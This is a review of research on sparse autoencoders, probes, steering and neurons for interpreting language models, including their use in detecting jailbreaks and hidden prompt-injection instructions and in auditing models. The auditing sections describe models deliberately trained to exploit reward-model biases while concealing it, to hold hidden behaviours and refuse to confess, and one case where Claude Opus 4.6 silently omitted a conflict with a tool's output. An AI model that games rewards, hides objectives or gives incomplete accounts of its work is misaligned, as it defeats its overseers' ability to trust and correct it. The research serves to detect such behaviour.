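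Distribution shift is the most informative of the four conditions, because a latent for a real concept should still work when the wording changes. In the "living room" task, one latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64, and it didn't fire at all on the French phrase. Its automatic description mentioned living rooms and parlours in houses or apartments, but didn't mention that it was limited to certain languages.

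The researchers also checked whether the probes failed because they included irrelevant latents. For three of the tasks, they took the eight latents that differed most between the classes and had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but didn't help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so most of the problem lay in the relevant latents.

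### A stronger baseline for whole texts

These results seemed to conflict with a 2024 Anthropic study, in which SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting questions about biological weapons. That study took each latent's highest value across all tokens in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

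But the baseline was still reading only the last token. The Anthropic study had given its baseline the whole prompt too, by taking the highest value of each dimension of the activations. This works badly because individual dimensions usually have no meaning of their own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better alternative, a probe that learns which tokens to look at:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

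Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector v works like an ordinary probe, and q determines the weight aₜ given to each token. Adding this probe to the baselines lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

SAE probes still outperformed the baselines on some datasets, so they have some use as classifiers. But more than half of their apparent gain from reading the whole text came from comparing them with a weak baseline.

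### Finding faults in the datasets

Unlike raw probes, latents come with descriptions, which Kantamneni and colleagues used to look for problems in their data. In a task to classify texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT, one latent had an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space.

Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences. It fired on many sentences labeled correct in CoLA, a dataset of grammar judgements, including "An example of these substances be tobacco." A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of CoLA's labels.

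Ordinary probes also led to both discoveries. When the researchers ran the human-or-AI probe over more than 2 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. A logistic regression trained on CoLA also picked out mislabelled sentences, including the one about tobacco.

The grammar latent's one advantage was on sentences where the language models' labels differed from the original ones. There it matched the models' labels more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

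Kantamneni and Engels still found the SAE considerably easier to use, because public websites already list what each latent responds to. They also point out that a probe combines everything into one score, so their simple check might miss a false cue that ranked only second or third in importance, while separate latents could reveal it.

The descriptions were not always reliable. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

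### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test closer to a real safety problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in user prompts, even when the prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-authored both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

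The team trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. They added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making prompts harmless. A probe that had only learned to recognise the training jailbreaks or alarming words would do badly on this test.

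The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAE probes did worse:

- Probes on a single latent could not even fit the training data well.
- Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones.
- SAEs with extra training on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

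The team had predicted the opposite pattern, with SAE probes slightly behind on familiar data and ahead on new jailbreaks.

Another linear probe was trained on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation. It could use every dimension, so it was not limited by having too few latents. Its AUC on familiar test prompts was only 0.002 lower than that of the probe on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the chat-trained one. At an AUC of about 0.95, a probe ranks roughly one positive-negative pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. The SAE had evidently lost or distorted information that was unimportant for ordinary prompts but mattered for new jailbreaks.

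Latents also helped this team clean its data. A latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such cues before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. The result therefore slightly understates the practical value of an SAE.

### Why the team moved away from SAEs

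Smith and colleagues offered four possible explanations for the failure and suspected a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely, or it may have missed some of them. The dictionary may also contain latents for misleading cues as well as real concepts, as in the example of the full stop, so that sparsity gives no reason to prefer the right ones.

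The team announced that it would give basic SAE research lower priority. It called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". The decision also rested on known defects such as absorption, and on other groups' negative results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer them, including results from the AxBench benchmark. The few successes seemed to involve rather artificial tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives.

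This was a judgement about research priorities, and the team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. Google DeepMind released a second collection, Gemma Scope 2, later in 2025. But the team concluded that current SAEs are far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, and said it was unclear whether such a set exists.

### Recognising unanswerable questions

Linear probes don't always generalise as well as they did in the DeepMind study. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that track whether Gemma 2 can answer a question. They searched a dictionary of about 131,000 latents using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions paired with passages that may or may not contain the answer.

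The main results used each latent's value before the threshold that switches it off. At that point a latent is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, like a linear probe whose weights were fixed during SAE training. The comparison was therefore between one direction fitted to the labels and the best of 131,000 directions the SAE had already learned. On SQuAD, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and the linear probe reached about 0.9. If none of the latents had carried any information, the highest score in the search would have been only about 0.55, by chance.

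The results were mixed on four other kinds of questions. In layer 31, both methods recognised equations with undefined variables. A few latents matched the linear probe on another set of passages and questions. Some latents did well on questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people, where the linear probe did badly, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. The linear probe's performance on new datasets also varied a lot with the sample of SQuAD questions used to train it.

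Heindrich and colleagues searched for latents on each dataset separately and always found one with an accuracy above 80%. In layer 20, the good latents for equations, celebrities and yes-or-no questions differed from those found on SQuAD. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not make the probes transfer better than the best single latent.

So the dictionary contained useful features, but the usual search couldn't find them without labelled examples of each kind of question. A safety auditor would have the same problem with a concept like deception, which also takes many forms.

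### Comparisons on newer models

More recent work shows that the ranking depends on the model. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model processes. The study used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total and tested each classifier on a dataset left out of its training. The SAE classifiers used the whole dictionary instead of a few chosen latents. Their average accuracy, weighted by dataset size, was:

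| Model | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Gemma Scope 2) | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |

The Gemma result is the clearest exception to the 2025 pattern. However, the probe on Gemma's raw activations ranked prompts well, with an AUC of 0.920. Its low accuracy may come partly from a cut-off that didn't suit the new datasets, which is easier to fix than a missing concept.

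The averages also make the result for Llama 3.1 8B look clearer than it is. The SAE classifier was more accurate on 9 of the 17 test datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18). About 70% of the overall difference comes from one large dataset of hidden instructions, on which the SAE classifier scored 26% and the raw probe scored 63%. The raw probe also had a higher AUC over all the prompts (0.912 compared with 0.838).

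Fomin's analysis of individual latents weakens the original argument for SAE probes. Fomin examined the 50 most influential latents and counted one as a shortcut if removing any one dataset cut its weight in the classifier to less than half or reversed the weight's sign. By this measure, 28% of the latents on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma were shortcuts. Latents also identified which dataset a prompt came from more accurately than raw activations did (96.6% against 89.1%). SAEs evidently separate misleading cues at least as cleanly as useful ones, which fits the DeepMind team's fourth explanation.

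### Whether these experiments test SAEs at all

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He argued that this could be false however good the SAE is, so even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept and nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than linear ones.

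The researchers largely accept the logic of this objection. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues became less sure that an ideal SAE should beat linear probes. But the objection doesn't explain all the evidence. The DeepMind probe on full reconstructions had no sparsity limit, yet it still lost about 0.04 to 0.05 of AUC on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and that loss comes from the SAE. A member of the DeepMind team also replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

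Marks thinks it is fairer to let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which Marks co-wrote, reduced a classifier's reliance on gender by blocking latents that people had recognised as related to it. This required no data labelled by gender. Marks now thinks the task was easier than expected, because deleting gendered words from the text also works well.

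Two of the experiments above tested something similar without a person studying the latents, and the gains were small. Kantamneni and colleagues had o1 select latents by their descriptions, which gained at most about 0.05. Fomin removed the 22 shortcut latents found on Gemma, which raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

### Whether better SAEs would win

Two of the DeepMind team's explanations involve shortcomings in the SAEs that future versions might fix. So far, newer SAE designs have brought little improvement on these tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats older ones on SAEBench's probing tasks but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets.

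Better encoding looks more promising. An ordinary SAE calculates its latents in a single step. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests DL-FISTA, which instead searches for a good sparse description of each activation. On eight datasets with Gemma 2 2B, DL-FISTA was on average 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a TopK SAE. It also beat the probe on raw activations on six of the eight, but by an average of only 0.2 points.

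Weak encoders therefore explain part of the shortfall, and a better encoder can roughly match a linear probe. But researchers expected a list of the model's concepts to have a clear advantage over probes, which these results don't yet show. The eight datasets also didn't test unfamiliar kinds of text, where the DeepMind team found the largest losses.

### Whether the question favours the probe

Another commenter in the same discussion called the comparison unfair because it starts from a human concept. A linear probe is trained on labels that define harmful intent exactly as the test does. An SAE is trained without labels, so one of its latents might represent the model's own slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent". That latent would score lower than the probe on the test, yet it might predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter suggested testing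 whether latents predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

This is a good argument against treating the probe's direction as the model's real concept, since the probe shows only that the information is present in a simple form. But people who want to check a model for harmful intent also start from a human concept. If the dictionary contains only "schmarmful intent", they need to know how that differs from harmful intent before they can rely on it.

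Probes are limited by their need for labelled examples, though they may need very few. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used one to ten positive examples to train probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. Using all the available negative examples, instead of matching the number of positive ones, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. They caution that spam is an easy concept for a language model, and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on complex misbehaviour.

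Someone still has to supply those first examples, so a probe can't find a problem that nobody has thought of. None of these comparisons tests whether SAEs can find such problems, a use the DeepMind team still considered promising.

The comparisons with linear probes bear on the hope that SAEs could provide a complete list of a model's features. Marks wrote that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation, and that those people should probably change their views substantially. One of the DeepMind researchers now compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group similar data and can suggest hypotheses, and no longer expects SAEs to discover the "true representational directions" that a model uses.

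## Steering, auditing and finding unknown concepts

An SAE's dictionary could be useful even if it only groups similar activations. Researchers use SAEs to change what a model writes (steering), to find patterns that nobody thought to look for, and to search models for hidden problems (auditing). Some of these uses only need the latents to provide helpful hints, while others need them to match the model's own features.

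### How steering works

To steer a model with a latent, researchers add a multiple of its decoder direction d to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The number α sets the strength. Some studies instead fix the latent at a chosen value α, decode, and add back the SAE's reconstruction error e. If the latent's original value was z, the result is

$$\hat{x} + (\alpha - z)\,d + e = x + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

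This is the same operation with a smaller push when the latent is already active.

Adding αd to the residual stream affects the output partly by directly changing token scores. At the end of the model, each candidate token's score is the dot product of the residual stream with that token's own vector u, so the addition raises the score by α(u·d), ignoring normalisation. If α is 4 and u·d is 0.5, the score rises by 2, which makes the token e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to a token whose score stays the same. Later layers also process the altered vector and may change the output in ways that are harder to predict.

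Steering a model too strongly ruins its text. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give the example of steering Gemma 2 with a latent for hair. Weak steering had no effect, moderate steering made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, and strong steering made it repeat the word "hair" over and over.

Early steering results were mixed. At Google DeepMind, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked with an existing method that made GPT-2 XL angrier by adding the difference between its activations on "Anger" and "Calm". Using a single latent for anger instead of the whole difference produced more angry words for the same damage to the model's predictions. But when they tried to make the model talk about weddings, a combination of hand-picked latents with clear meanings did worse than the original method.

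### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a much larger scale. It used two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and took 500 concepts per layer from the public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The methods that learn from labels had 144 training examples per concept. Half of these contained the concept, and GPT-4o mini wrote that half.

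In the detection task, each method had to recognise the concept in new texts, including some that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

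$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and tested it on the other half.

The average results over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
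|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
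| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Difference-in-means is a fairer comparison because, like an SAE latent, it steers with a single direction, which is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. It still beat the SAE on both tasks.

The concepts came from the SAEs' own latents, which should have helped the SAEs. But using labelled examples instead of descriptions to choose latents raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many descriptions were evidently poor guides to what the latents detect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, about the same as the latents chosen with labelled examples.

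The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation is c(1, 0) + n(1, 1), where c is the strength of the concept and n is the strength of something unrelated. The activation's dot product with the probe direction (1, −1) is exactly c, because the n terms cancel. But (1, −1) equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to the activation raises c by 2 and also lowers n by 1.

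### Choosing better latents

Arad and colleagues argue that many of the latents in AxBench were unsuitable for steering. They distinguish input latents, which respond to patterns in the text, from output latents, which make the model produce particular tokens. To find output latents, they list the 20 tokens that each latent's direction should promote most. They then strengthen the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how probable the highest-ranked of these tokens becomes. The method needs no labelled data and only one run of the model per latent.

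Few latents were strong as both input and output latents. Input latents were common in early layers and output latents in late ones. One early-layer latent fired on "primary", and its direction should also have promoted that word, but strengthening it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary".

The researchers repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

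| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, AxBench result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

SAE scores were roughly triple those in AxBench, but part of the increase appeared before any selection. At layer 31, repeating the evaluation without selection produced about three quarters of the increase. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may be responsible. The averages for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts, but the selected SAE average excludes every concept whose latent failed the test, so the higher average doesn't apply to a user who needs one of those concepts.

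In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the latents' descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched each tag to latents that fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. After filtering, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. For several forums, steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score, though prompting still did better. Selecting latents by output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that accurate labels mattered more here.

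This method chooses concepts to suit the latents, whereas a user usually starts with a concept. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, so these concepts may have been easier. Still, the latents often made the model write about the topics in their new labels, which is better evidence for those labels than firing patterns alone. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

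Feature splitting may also make it harder to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering, and suggests adding latents with similar directions. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the similarity of a latent's direction to its neighbours partly predicts how strongly it must be steered, though the relationship was weaker in deep layers.

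Better selection therefore closes much of the gap to fine-tuning, at least for the concepts that survive it, but not the gap to prompting.

### Known and unknown concepts

Steering and classification both start with a concept someone has already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains the negative results. Someone who knows the concept can write a prompt or train a probe, and has little need for an SAE. An SAE is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has named, because it produces thousands of unlabeled candidates that a researcher can search for ones that predict something of interest.

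Their main example is a study by Rajiv Movva and others of what makes people click on news headlines. The method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on text embeddings of the headlines.
2. Select the latents that best predict how much engagement a headline receives.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and treat the description as a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests receive more engagement".

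The researchers compared the SAE method with selecting dimensions of the embeddings directly, asking a language model for hypotheses, topic modelling and counting short phrases. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these baselines, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva co-wrote both papers, so the argument and its main example are not independent.

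The method can work with faulty latents because researchers can check the hypotheses without the SAE. Suppose a latent for protests misses a third of the headlines about protests. A researcher can still get the idea from it that protests predict engagement. A person or a language model can then label every headline directly to test the idea, so the latent's gaps don't affect the result. A classifier that relied on the latent would keep making errors on the headlines it misses.

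Peng and colleagues also cite Lindsey and colleagues' work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" before it began the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhyme in advance, and experiments that altered the activations supported this. Testing a claim about how a model works requires this kind of experiment, because relabelling the text can only test claims about the text.

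The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the evidence fairly well, but success at discovery is easier to show than failure. The main study counts the useful hypotheses the method found, but nobody knows how many it missed. Auditing a model with a planted problem is a stricter test, because the researchers know what the auditor should find.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

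Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a test in 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a made-up Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases of these reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Human research teams who had not been told about this objective then tried to discover it.

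Auditing agents based on language models later played the same game in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective.

The SAE's contribution depended heavily on its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the earlier agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. The SAE may therefore have mainly helped the agents search the training data for incriminating passages. Such a search is useful to a developer who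 has the data, but the result doesn't show that an SAE can reveal an objective that the data never describe.

*AuditBench* tested SAEs on many more models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

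The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target model to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target model.

This is a problem for the argument about unknown concepts, because the agent did not know the behaviour in advance. But the agent may not have used the SAE well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed relevant evidence that the agent ignored or misinterpreted. The SAE tool also used activations from only 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the rarer behaviours.

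The number of activations to inspect is another obstacle. If an SAE activates 100 latents per token, a 1,000-token answer produces 100,000 activations, many of them related to grammar or individual words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes turn-averaged SAEs, which average the residual stream over a whole message before finding latents, so the message has only about as many active latents as one token normally would.

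In preliminary tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, a judge used SAE latents to pick the right message out of ten. It succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary latents, which often respond to specific words in the message, and 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents. But 77% of the time, the judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of the message. For a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the strongest turn-averaged latent was related to incorrect answers, while the strongest ordinary latents were related to digits and arithmetic.

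### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replace the list of latents with text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards a small error:

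$$\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(\text{verbaliser}(h))\rVert^2$$

Starting from two copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained the copies on summaries of text. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Unlike an SAE, an NLA has no fixed list of concepts and can describe a combination that no single SAE latent represents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the 2025 auditing game with a new agent, and trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes,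 but none for the idea that these were known biases of reward models.

The comparison somewhat favours NLAs. The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so it inherited the model's knowledge of the invented study, while the SAE learned only from generic text. The researchers also extended an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The result also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained on a later layer named individual biases but not the underlying objective. Even so, NLAs found something SAEs missed when neither had seen the incriminating documents in training.

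The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain invented details. One description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another might name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. Invented details remained common throughout training, although claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes or recurred over several tokens. Readers can't check claims about the model's reasoning against the text, as they can with claims about the text itself.

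The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Descriptions of SAE latents can also be wrong, but anyone can check them against the latent's activity. Running the verbaliser also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

Anthropic used both tools in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then traced how SAE latents influenced the answer, and found that a latent for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and had more influence than the corresponding latent for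 the tool's result. The SAE provided a separate check on the NLA's explanation, which could have been made up, but it wasn't the source of the discovery.

### Leads, explanations and guarantees

A lead can be useful even if it is partly wrong, as long as it is worth checking. In another case from the Opus 4.6 assessment, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language. Turn-averaged latents can also provide good leads, although the average they describe need not match the model's activation at any token.

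A direction can work for steering without being a true feature, as long as it has the right effect without too many side effects. For example, difference-in-means directions can steer a model, though nobody claims they are the model's basic units.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents could explain a model's behaviour. The agents predicted whether a specific change to a prompt would change the behaviour, and the researchers ran the changed prompts to check. In one case, Gemma made a coding error, apparently because some parameter names were misleading, so renaming the parameters should have prevented the error. Agents with an SAE, an NLA or a similar tool that answers questions about activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

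The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. Most of these behaviours were simpler than the ones that safety assessments examine, so the tools might be more useful in those assessments. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive until someone shows this.

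An SAE has to meet the strictest requirement when an auditor wants to conclude that a model has no hidden objective because no suspicious latent fired. Every relevant feature would need a matching latent that fires whenever the feature is active. In *AuditBench*, every model had a hidden behaviour and the SAE rarely helped the agent find it, so finding nothing with an SAE is weak evidence that a model is safe.

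## Comparisons with the model's own neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because a model's own neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than they seemed. If they are about as easy to interpret as SAE latents, there is much less reason to train an SAE, because neurons require no extra training.

### Why neurons are a demanding baseline

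Neurons are part of the model's own computation, while SAE latents belong to a separate network. Using neurons requires no extra training, so the set of neurons doesn't depend on an SAE's width, sparsity setting or seed. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, so a circuit made of them needs no error nodes.

In many recent models, including Llama 3.1, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

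$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Here x is the input to the block of neurons, and g and u are the neuron's learned weights. The first factor is the gate. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the neuron has little effect unless its gate is open. The neuron then adds hw to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector.

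Suppose g·x is 3, which makes the gate 2.86. If u·x is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7w. If u·x is −2, the neuron adds −5.7w, which pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. A neuron can therefore have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Researchers call these its two poles.

The whole block adds up the contributions of its neurons:

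$$\text{output} = \sum_i h_i\,w_i$$

An MLP layer's output is a sum of its neurons' output vectors, each weighted by the neuron's activation. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with neurons in place of latents, but the sum is exact. Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons already supply more directions than the space has dimensions.

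### What triggers a neuron and what it writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give three reasons why the field moved away from neurons: a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and recalling one fact seems to involve many neurons. They tested all three objections.

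The first objection concerns a neuron's trigger, the text that makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what the neuron writes to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers seem unrelated, but the neuron contributes the name "John" both times, because the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of the neuron's trigger doesn't mention John.

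They used the Jacobian lens to read what a neuron writes. According to Anthropic, the lens averages Jacobians, which measure how strongly outputs depend on inputs, over many positions in text. The average can be used to read out the concepts a model represents at a given layer. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average, so a readout can be misleading.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The third objection was partly right, because making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

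The 1% figure measures something different from the older studies. Bricken and colleagues' annotator, who usually couldn't guess what a neuron represented, was judging what triggered it. Judged by its triggers, the John neuron is still a mixture. It would also be a poor detector of password cracking, because it would activate on Bible study too. A neuron's output is more useful than its trigger for predicting the model's next words, but working out what the model has detected in its input requires the trigger as well.

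### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with SAEs. The researchers measured how many units it takes to account for Llama 3.1 8B choosing the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each of the benchmark's four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find the important units and 40 other pairs to test them.

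They scored every unit by its estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb and put the highest-scoring ones in the circuit. Then they set all the other units to their average values. Faithfulness, the measure from the AI Safety Camp experiments on SAE errors, is the share of the preference that remains. Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit's units are set to their averages.

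Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and this gap is 0 when every unit is set to its average. If the gap is 3.8 with the circuit alone and 0.2 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 (a perfect circuit scores 1) and completeness is 0.05 (a perfect circuit scores 0).

Earlier comparisons made neurons look bad partly because they didn't measure the neurons' activations directly. They used the coordinates of the block's output, after the model has multiplied each activation by the neuron's vector w. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2 and its w is (0.6, 0.8), it contributes 1.2 to one coordinate and 1.6 to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron's contribution spreads over as many as 4,096 coordinates, where it mixes with the contributions of all the other neurons. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits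 built from the output coordinates.

That still left neurons slightly behind SAEs. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they estimated each unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit in steps from its value in the singular sentence to its value in the plural one and adds up the estimated effects. They replaced it with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers for a given sentence and needs one backward pass instead of ten. For example, if a neuron's value rises by 2 between the two sentences and each increase of 1 adds 0.4 to the preference, its score is 0.8. They used RelP only to select units and ran the final test on the original model.

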